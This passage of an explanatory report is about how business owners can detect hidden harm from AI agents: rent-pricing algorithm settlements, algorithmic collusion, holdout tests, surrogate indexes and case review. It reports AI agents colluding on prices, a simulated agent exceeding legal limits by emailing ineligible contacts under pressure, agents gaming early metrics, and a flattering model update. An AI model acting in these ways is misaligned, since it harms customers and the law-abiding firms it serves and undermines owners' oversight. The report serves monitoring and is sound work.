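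Landlords were still settling separately that year. In September the District of Columbia reached agreements worth $9.3 million with two of them, according to *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* (Monterose, 2026). In October a court in Nashville approved settlements in the tenants' case. They total $359,925,000, according to the tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The money is to be shared among people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right.

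### RealPage's defence

RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit" when the case began, according to Fortune (2024). It has also said that its software sets prices for fewer than 10% of American rental homes and that landlords use its recommendations less than half the time (Fortune, 2025).

Both figures could be correct without refuting the government's case, because tenants look for an apartment in one city, and the software's share was much higher in some cities. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

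The complaint acknowledges that landlords accepted only 40% to 50% of recommendations by RealPage's definition, which requires the final rent to be within 1% of the recommended one, but adds that more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation. On a rent of $1,500, 5% is $75 in either direction. The rent would often be within that range even if a manager ignored the software and left it unchanged, so the 85% figure is weak evidence that the software influenced rents.

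RealPage also claims that its use of private data led to fewer vacancies and helped competition, according to Fortune (2025). This could be true in some cases. A landlord who overestimates demand may ask too much and leave an apartment empty for months, when a better forecast would have given her reason to lower the rent.

The government replies that landlords could get any legitimate benefit without sharing private data. In the complaint, the landlord Willow Bridge says a competing product recommended rents well for about half the price, without RealPage's market data. Another client complained in June 2023 that the software was barely lowering rents although many apartments were available. RealPage explained that, by the model's estimate, leasing fewer apartments in that building at higher prices would earn more. Neither side has had to prove at trial what happened to rents and vacancies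 overall.

### Did the landlords lose money?

Greystar agreed to pay $50 million to settle the tenants' case. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Greystar* (2025), the company also agreed to pay $7 million to nine states and manages nearly 950,000 apartments. The two payments come to about $60 per apartment.

Greystar may not have used RealPage's software in all of these apartments, so the payment for each affected apartment could be higher. The table spreads the payment over the 85 months that the tenants' settlement covers. No court has established an overcharge, so the last column uses the lowest gain that RealPage advertised, 2%, which is $30 a month on a rent of $1,500.

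| Share of Greystar's apartments using the software | Payment per affected apartment | Payment per month over 85 months | Months of a 2% gain needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $60 | $0.71 | 2 |
| Half | $120 | $1.41 | 4 |
| A quarter | $240 | $2.82 | 8 |

A 2% gain over the whole period would be worth $2,550 per apartment. Some of that might have come from better forecasting, which is legal. But if half of Greystar's apartments used the software, the conduct in the lawsuits would have earned more than the settlements cost, even if it produced only one-twentieth of the gain. RealPage's 2% is a sales claim, and the true gain may have been smaller, but an overcharge of $3 a month would have covered the payments in every row of the table.

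These sums count the rent as Greystar's income, but in many buildings it works for an owner who receives most of the money. If Greystar earned a fee of 3% of rent, it would receive 90 cents of each extra $30, or about $77 per apartment over the 85 months. That is more than $60 but less than $120, so Greystar could have lost money on software that made the buildings' owners richer.

The $360 million total for all the companies in the tenants' settlement is also small per apartment. A RealPage sales representative said in 2023 that the company's pricing products covered about 4.8 million apartments. At that count, the total comes to $75 per apartment, or 88 cents a month.

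The landlords also paid lawyers' fees and faced years of bad publicity. Greystar's five-year agreement with the states required it to appoint an antitrust compliance officer, according to The Real Deal (2025). Landlords risked more than they paid in the settlements, because tenants who win a federal antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A landlord that lost at trial might have paid far more than $60 per apartment.

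The case is good evidence that legal exposure can grow unnoticed in a landlord's own records, but it doesn't show that the exposure cost landlords more than they earned by using the software. They may well have profited despite the legal risk, and if the allegations are true, tenants bore most of the cost.

### Coordination without shared data

The settlement with RealPage restricts the sharing of private data, but pricing software may be able to keep prices high without such data. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that had begun using pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software, and the rise began about a year later. One explanation is that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting a competitor is unprofitable when the competitor cuts its price in response.

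Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. If they identified the stations correctly, then after three months an owner reviewing the software would have seen no increase in profit, and a regulator would have seen no harm to drivers.

Language models can also arrive at high prices without being told to cooperate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could see one another's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. An owner could therefore unknowingly encourage this behaviour,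 for example by telling her agent to avoid price wars.

The agents that fixed prices in Vending-Bench did so by email, which would give a prosecutor written evidence of an agreement, while Fish and colleagues' agents left only a list of prices. Under federal law, companies that only react to one another's prices generally don't violate Section 1, so an owner whose agent does the same may face little legal risk now, even if her customers pay as much as they would under an illegal agreement.

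New laws can change that risk even when the software stays the same. Fortune reports that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances. New York's law covers residential landlords. California's, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to other industries. It forbids companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from pressuring anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices.

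California's definition of such an algorithm includes software that uses competitors' public data. RealPage's federal settlement allows software that uses only public rents, but a landlord using it could still break California's law if she and her competitors had agreed to follow the software's recommendations.

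## What monitoring can catch, and what each method misses

A landlord could not have found her legal risk by studying her own rents. Other hidden losses do show up in an owner's records, but she needs a comparison to recognise them. The most reliable comparison is with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of customers whom the agent doesn't serve. Seasons, prices and rivals affect both groups alike, so if a larger share of the agent's customers leaves, and the difference is more than chance would explain, the agent is probably the cause.

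### How many customers a holdout needs

The agent in the example shop raised monthly churn from 2.0% to 2.2%. To detect this, the owner needs the following number of observations in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is churn without the agent and p₂ is churn with it. An observation is a customer-month, meaning one customer watched for one month. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance moves the number of departures. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the owner an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, uses a formula of the same form in a study of experiments at Netflix. For the shop, it gives

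n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600.

If half of the shop's 100,000 customers deal with the agent and half with people, the owner has enough observations in under two months. The agent's total losses overtake its savings around month 38, and without a holdout she might notice nothing until long after that.

Less harmful agents are much harder to catch. Each lost customer costs the shop about $500 in future margin, so the monthly saving of $30,000 offsets the loss of 60 customers, or a 0.06-percentage-point rise in churn. An agent that raised churn by slightly more than that would lose the owner money, but she would need about 866,000 customer-months in each group to detect the increase, which would take more than 17 months.

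The formula also holds only if customers react at once. If unhappy customers stay until their subscriptions end, the owner has to keep the two groups apart until then, however many customers she has.

She can choose how many customers the agent serves during the test. The table shows how long she would need to detect the rise to 2.2%, and what the test would cost her if the agent is harmful and if it is harmless.

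| Customers served by the agent | Months needed | Future margin lost if it is harmful | Savings given up if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.1 | $770,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | $81,000 | $24,000 |
| 10% | 4.6 | $46,000 | $125,000 |

Facebook holds back only 0.5% of its users, but that is about 15 million people. If the shop held back 5% of its customers, it would lose little of the savings, but the owner would need eight months to notice the harm. An owner who suspects an agent may drive customers away should start by giving it only a small share of customers.

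### Why the owner has to test the whole agent

Suppose that the rise to 2.2% comes from 20 small changes to the agent, each of which adds 0.01 percentage points to churn. One change might shorten its replies, and another might make it offer refunds a little later in the conversation. To test one of them, the owner would need

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0197) / 0.0001² ≈ 30.8 million

customer-months in each group. With 50,000 customers in each, that would take 616 months, or about 51 years. The formula squares the difference in churn, so an effect one-twentieth as large needs about 400 times as many observations.

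The owner could therefore test all 20 changes, find no significant harm from any of them, adopt them all and lose 200 extra customers a month. Chou reports that most changes to a subscription service affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect.

The owner can detect the combined effect by keeping one group of customers off the agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that Facebook maintains its holdout for a similar reason, to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. But the owner can't tell from the result which of the 20 changes to undo. If each change did equal harm and she undid ten of them for half the customers, churn would differ by 0.1 points between the groups, which would take her more than six months to detect.

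Spending is usually a much noisier measure, though an owner may prefer to compare it because she ultimately cares about money. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median margin of error on a campaign's return spanned more than 100 percentage points, so a measured return of 25% could mean anything from a loss of 25% to a gain of 75%.

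*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person and has to raise sales per person by 35 cents over two weeks to earn a 25% return. People spend an average of $7 in those two weeks, but the standard deviation is $75 because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. A retailer running an experiment on 200,000 people would fail to find any effect 74% of the time.

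If spending varied as much in the example shop, the owner would need about 450 million customers in each group to detect the agent's effect on average spending after one month. The agent raises churn by a tenth but at first lowers spending by only 0.2%, so counting the customers who leave is a far better way to detect this kind of harm early.

Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A World Bank blog post about their work suggests that firms may find it at least as hard to judge other business practices, which could explain why many don't adopt good ones. Noisy results could likewise lead an owner to keep a bad agent or reject a good one.

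### Losses that a holdout misses

A holdout measures only the difference between two groups, so it misses harm that reaches both. Suppose customers who have dealt with the agent warn their friends, which adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's churn. Churn is then 2.3% among customers the agent serves and 2.1% in the holdout. The owner finds a difference of 0.2 points, although the agent has added 0.3 points to the churn of the customers it serves. The comparison also leaves out people who heard the warnings and never became customers.

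A chain of shops could reduce this problem by introducing the agent in some towns and not others, since friends often live in the same town. But a chain with 20 towns would have only 20 units to compare, and towns differ in many ways that affect sales.

A company's legal standing has no comparison group. If an agent sends unlawful emails to half of the company's customers, a regulator can penalise the whole company, so the other half don't show what would have happened without the agent. The owner has to check the agent's conduct against the law.

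Small firms may have too few customers for a holdout to be useful. A shop with 2,000 customers, half of them in the holdout, would need 80 months to detect the same rise in churn, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent several times.

Even a large company's experiments may miss some of its users. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) that short experiments overrepresent very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. Someone who buys from the shop twice a year may not encounter the agent in a two-month experiment.

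### How often short tests mislead

An owner who can't keep a holdout for long may still get a useful answer from a short one. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to discuss what companies know about long-term effects. Most thought that a change rarely looks good at first and then proves harmful, or the reverse. In 2012, for example, Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

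The experts named three kinds of exception: changes to the quality of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook once switched off several quality rules, including its rule against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People put more effort into reworking their searches, but gradually came back less often.

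In these cases the company gained activity or revenue by giving people something worse. An agent that raises its score by lowering quality does the same, so the general rarity of reversals is less reassuring for its owner. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop tests that show very large effects early on, so long-running tests aren't typical. And an effect that keeps its direction can still change size enough to alter a decision.

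### Predicting later losses from early signs

Owners who need an answer within weeks can try to predict the long-term effect from early measurements, called surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining several surrogates into one prediction.

The owner uses old records that cover a long period to estimate how well early behaviour predicts whether a customer will stay. She then runs a short experiment with the agent and measures the same early behaviour in both groups. She uses the relationship from the old records to predict whether each customer will stay, and compares the average prediction for the two groups.

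Suppose the shop's old records show that 90% of customers who buy something in a given month are still customers a year later, compared with 40% of those who don't. In the experiment, 77% of the holdout buy something in the first month, but only 73% of the agent's customers do. The predicted share who stay for a year is

holdout: 0.77 × 90% + 0.23 × 40% = 78.5%

agent: 0.73 × 90% + 0.27 × 40% = 76.5%.

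This is close to the truth, because 78.5% of customers remain after a year at 2.0% monthly churn and 76.6% remain at 2.2%. The owner could detect the difference in purchases with about 1,800 customers in each group.

The method requires random assignment, or something close to it, and two assumptions. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the agent affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. For example, if the owner already knows whether a customer bought something in the first month, also knowing whether she dealt with the agent must not improve the prediction. Surrogacy fails if the agent annoys customers who go on buying until they find another shop. The other assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between the early measurements and the long-term outcome in the old records also holds for the customers in the experiment.

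Athey and colleagues prove that the data the method uses can't be used to test whether these assumptions all hold. The old records don't include the agent, and the experiment ends before the long-term outcome is known.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, they built an index from the records of three other places in California. With six quarters of early data, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Averaging the programme's effect over those six quarters would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the effect later shrank.

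With only one quarter of data, however, the index predicted 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. An owner could easily mistake that small standard error for accuracy, because it doesn't account for errors beyond chance, such as those from a failed assumption. Sigerson and colleagues give the same warning about indexes that companies build from ordinary records.

### The test at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple version of the index on 200 experiments with 1,098 variations of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of each experiment to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from the prediction with those from the full data.

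The index and the full data led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. Other figures in the paper imply at most 92.5%, because the full data showed no significant effect for 79% of variations and the index showed none for 86.5%. An index that never found an effect would have matched the full data 79% of the time.

If a company had used the index to decide what to launch, 79% of the variations it launched would also have had a significant benefit in the full data. It would have launched 65% of all the variations with such a benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can accept this because shorter tests let it try more ideas. They estimate that the company would need to run 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements.

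An owner looking for hidden harm can't make up for misses in this way, because each harmful change she overlooks keeps costing her money. Reassuringly, the index never favoured a variation that the full data showed to be significantly harmful. But 63 days is short compared with the timescale of the losses in the example shop, and the first 14 of those days were part of the result the index was meant to predict.

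### When the agent can influence the early signs

Now suppose the shop's agent starts sending each customer a small discount near the end of the month. The share who buy something rises to 85%, and the index predicts that 82.5% of customers will stay for a year. But people who buy only because of a discount may not be loyal, and the agent still irritates as many customers as before. The share who actually stay is 76.6%, a fall of about two points where the index predicted a rise of four.

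In the old records, purchases predicted later loyalty partly because customers who were already loyal tended to buy. The discount raises purchases without affecting that existing loyalty. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses this problem, in which a hidden cause affects both the early measurement and the later outcome.

Athey and colleagues describe a similar failure with clickbait. If most of a company's past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people who aren't interested, so the predicted sales are too high.

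A company might find that users who are active after seven days are often active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day rises, but it is no longer a good predictor of who will stay. An expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called this "metric gaming".

An agent can do this without understanding the index. If the owner tries ten versions of the agent and keeps the one with the best index, she favours versions that raise early purchases, by whatever means. The more strongly she selects or trains on the index, the less she can trust its predictions.

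Using several surrogates helps. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks, because clickbait is less likely to raise both. An agent might still raise both, for example by making the website harder to use. The owner can also choose measurements the agent has little chance to influence, such as purchases in a shop where the agent doesn't work, and keep the index out of the agent's training.

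Researchers have recently tried to improve these predictions by learning from past experiments instead of ordinary records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found signs that both of the index's assumptions fail in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. One likely reason is that customers keep using a changed product after the early measurements end, so the change continues to affect them.

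Hartog and colleagues' method treats each past experiment as a single example. It finds the experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one, then uses them to predict the new experiment's later effect. They used the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55, and report better predictions than those from versions of the surrogate index that use similar summary data.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past experiments to compare early metrics by the long-term gains they would have led to. Netflix adopted a new metric and has since calculated it for 257 experiments. Chou's method combines an early metric with actual retention, and gives retention more weight as an experiment grows because larger experiments measure it more precisely.

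These methods need a collection of similar experiments, which most owners don't have. Sigerson and colleagues say that even many large organisations have too few, and that lessons from experiments with notifications could be very misleading when applied to a change in how a platform ranks its content. A shop's first agent may do harm in a way that none of the shop's earlier changes did. Owners therefore need some long comparisons, such as a holdout, to confirm that an early measurement still predicts what they care about.

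### Reading a random sample of cases

An owner can also look for bad treatment directly instead of waiting for customers to leave. Suppose the shop's agent has 10,000 conversations a month, and its 200 extra departures come from 200 conversations it handled badly. Those are 2% of all conversations, so a reviewer who reads 150 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. The holdout needed 80,600 customer-months in each group to detect the same problem.

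Reviewers need to choose conversations at random. If they read only those that led to complaints, they miss customers who left without complaining, and if they read only the cases the agent refers to a person, they miss the mistakes it failed to recognise.

Finding a bad conversation doesn't prove the agent is worse than the people it replaced, since people handle some conversations badly too. If the staff mishandle 2% and the agent 4%, the owner needs about 1,140 conversations from each to detect the difference. Reviewing both sets at five minutes per conversation would take about 190 hours. The reviewers should not know which conversations came from the agent, although they may recognize its style.

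Reviewers also need to check what happened afterwards, such as whether the agent paid the refunds it promised.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) provides evidence for checking the steps an agent takes as well as its final actions. Voroshilov simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong whose agent emailed quarterly updates. In the main version, only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts were clients who met the legal and professional conditions for receiving the updates. A manager kept pressing the agent to reach more people but never told it to ignore the rules.

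When the agent's instructions stated the conditions, it searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs under the heaviest pressure, but emailed such people in only four. A reviewer who read only the sent emails would therefore have found nothing wrong in most runs, while one who read the search records would have found a warning in every run. A search record doesn't show that the agent sent an email, though, and in most runs the agent went on to refuse the manager's requests.

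When the instructions left out the conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and contacted as many as 220 people in a single run. Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without their consent can lead to up to three years in prison. Reviewing the agent's records could have revealed this legal risk without a comparison group.

The simulation also shows how a reviewer might blame the agent for mistakes in the firm's records. Even without pressure, about a tenth of the people the agent emailed could not be shown to be eligible, because those records contradicted one another. Voroshilov used one fictional firm and mainly DeepSeek's chat model, so other owners can't use his percentages to predict how often their own agents will email such people.

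Random samples usually miss very rare faults. If the agent does something seriously unlawful in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 150 has only a 1.5% chance of including it. The owner can also search all the records, but only for dangers she already knows to look for, such as disclosures of personal data.

Some harm, like the harm RealPage is accused of causing, isn't visible in any single case. A review also has little value if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI released an update that flattered users despite some testers' doubts.

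### Asking customers later

A month after a conversation, a customer often knows more about how well the agent served her than she did when it ended. Later ratings distinguished the two shopping assistants far better than immediate ratings did, which is a good reason to ask customers for a second rating.

The owner could contact a random sample of customers after 30 days to ask whether the agent solved their problem, and again after 90 days to ask whether the solution had lasted. Thirty days is long enough for a customer to discover that a refund never arrived, but discovering that a product is faulty may take longer. A customer with a yearly subscription may not decide whether to leave until renewal, so the owner should time one of the contacts to follow that decision.

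Survey results can be almost useless when many customers don't reply. Suppose the owner contacts 1,000 customers, 600 reply, and 540 of those say the agent solved their problem. She might report a success rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 54%, if the agent solved none of the other 400 customers' problems, to 94%, if it solved all of them.

She can narrow this range by trying harder to reach a few of them. If she picks 50 of the 400 at random, calls until all of them answer, and finds that the agent solved 35 of their problems, her best estimate for the whole group is 82%. She learns more from those 50 calls than she would from another 500 replies from people who answer readily. She should also check whether the people who didn't reply have bought anything since, which doesn't depend on their answering.

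Even a large survey can miss a moderate loss. A survey of more than 50,000 Facebook users could not reliably detect differences smaller than about $3.18 a month, or roughly 10%, in how much people valued the service, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Asking about a specific problem is easier, but it won't show whether customers have slowly come to like the company less.

### Interviewing people who leave

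Hirschman's silent customers leave without giving a reason, but the owner can ask them for one. In the example shop, the agent drives away only one extra customer in every 500, but that is one in 11 of those who leave. If the owner interviews 50 randomly chosen former customers, the chance that at least one of them left because of the agent is 99%. If only a third of such people mention the agent, the owner still has an almost 80% chance of hearing about it.

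The owner can use the interviews to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how many people left because of the agent. Someone who left over a rude reply may blame the prices, and someone who was moving away may still complain about the agent. She needs a comparison to make that estimate. She could also interview leavers from the holdout and see whether they describe the same problems less often.

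This is harder for a company like Klarna, whose customers can simply stop using it. The owner has to decide when a customer counts as lost, perhaps after three months without a purchase. By then the customer may have forgotten the conversation that drove her away.

### Pooling complaints

Diffuse losses often produce too few complaints in any one place for anyone to notice a pattern. Suppose a shop receives 10 billing complaints in an average month and a new agent raises the average to 12. Chance alone usually moves the count by about 3 either way, so the owner has no reason to suspect the agent. If 50 similar shops use it, their monthly total rises from 500 to 600. Chance usually moves that total by only about 22, so the increase is obvious.

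The agent's supplier, a trade association or a regulator could collect these counts. A large owner can collect them from her own branches and combine complaints that arrive by telephone, email and social media. The shops would need to sort complaints in the same way and allow for anything else that affected all of them at once, such as a new tax. Competing shops should share complaint counts, not private data about prices.

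Pooling complaints makes a small increase easier to notice but misses customers who never complain. Customers also need a way to reach the owner that doesn't go through the agent.

### Waiting before judging the agent

An owner can also keep using an agent but postpone deciding whether to expand, reward or retrain it. Several long experiments, including Pandora's, show why this might help. Sigerson and colleagues describe how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Someone who judged the change in the third week might have cancelled an improvement, so waiting can also protect an agent that treats customers well.

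How long an owner should wait before measuring an effect depends on how fast it develops. Experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, half of the eventual effect on daily users appears in about a month. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, 88% has appeared after three months. If half of the effect took a year to appear, an owner who waited three months would see only 16%.

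Waiting doesn't explain what caused a loss, so the owner still needs a holdout or some other comparison.

Waiting for a verdict also does more harm if a harmful agent already serves every customer, so the owner should delay the full rollout until she has one. She loses less if the agent serves only a tenth of her customers in the meantime.

The agent may also change before the results arrive. If its supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, a one-year result covers several different agents. The owner can keep the same holdout throughout and learn whether using agents has been worthwhile overall, but not whether the newest version is better or worse than the last. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for long experiments in general.

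### The methods compared

The figures in the table come from the example shop where they apply.

| Method | Delay | Data needed | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout from the whole agent | Under two months if customers react at once, otherwise longer | 80,600 customer-months per group | Savings given up on held-out customers | Shared reputation, legal standing, which change did the harm |
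| Surrogate index | Weeks | Long records of past customers and a short experiment | Analysis, and some long experiments to check it | Harm that bypasses the early signs, or early signs that the agent can influence |
| Review of random cases | Days | 150 cases to find a fault in 2% of them, or 1,140 per group to compare the agent with staff | Reviewers' time | Rare faults, and harm visible only across many cases |
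| Contact after 30 and 90 days | One to three months | A random sample, including people who don't reply at first | Repeated calls and messages | Later harm, and problems customers can't recognise |
| Interviews with leavers | Until customers leave | About 50 interviews | Interviewers' time | The size of the loss, and reasons people forget or don't give |
| Pooled complaints | Weeks to months | Counts from many shops or branches | Agreeing on categories and sharing records | Customers who don't complain |
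| Postponed verdict | Months to years | Later outcomes and a comparison group | Slower expansion of a good agent | Anything nobody measures, and changes to the agent during the wait |
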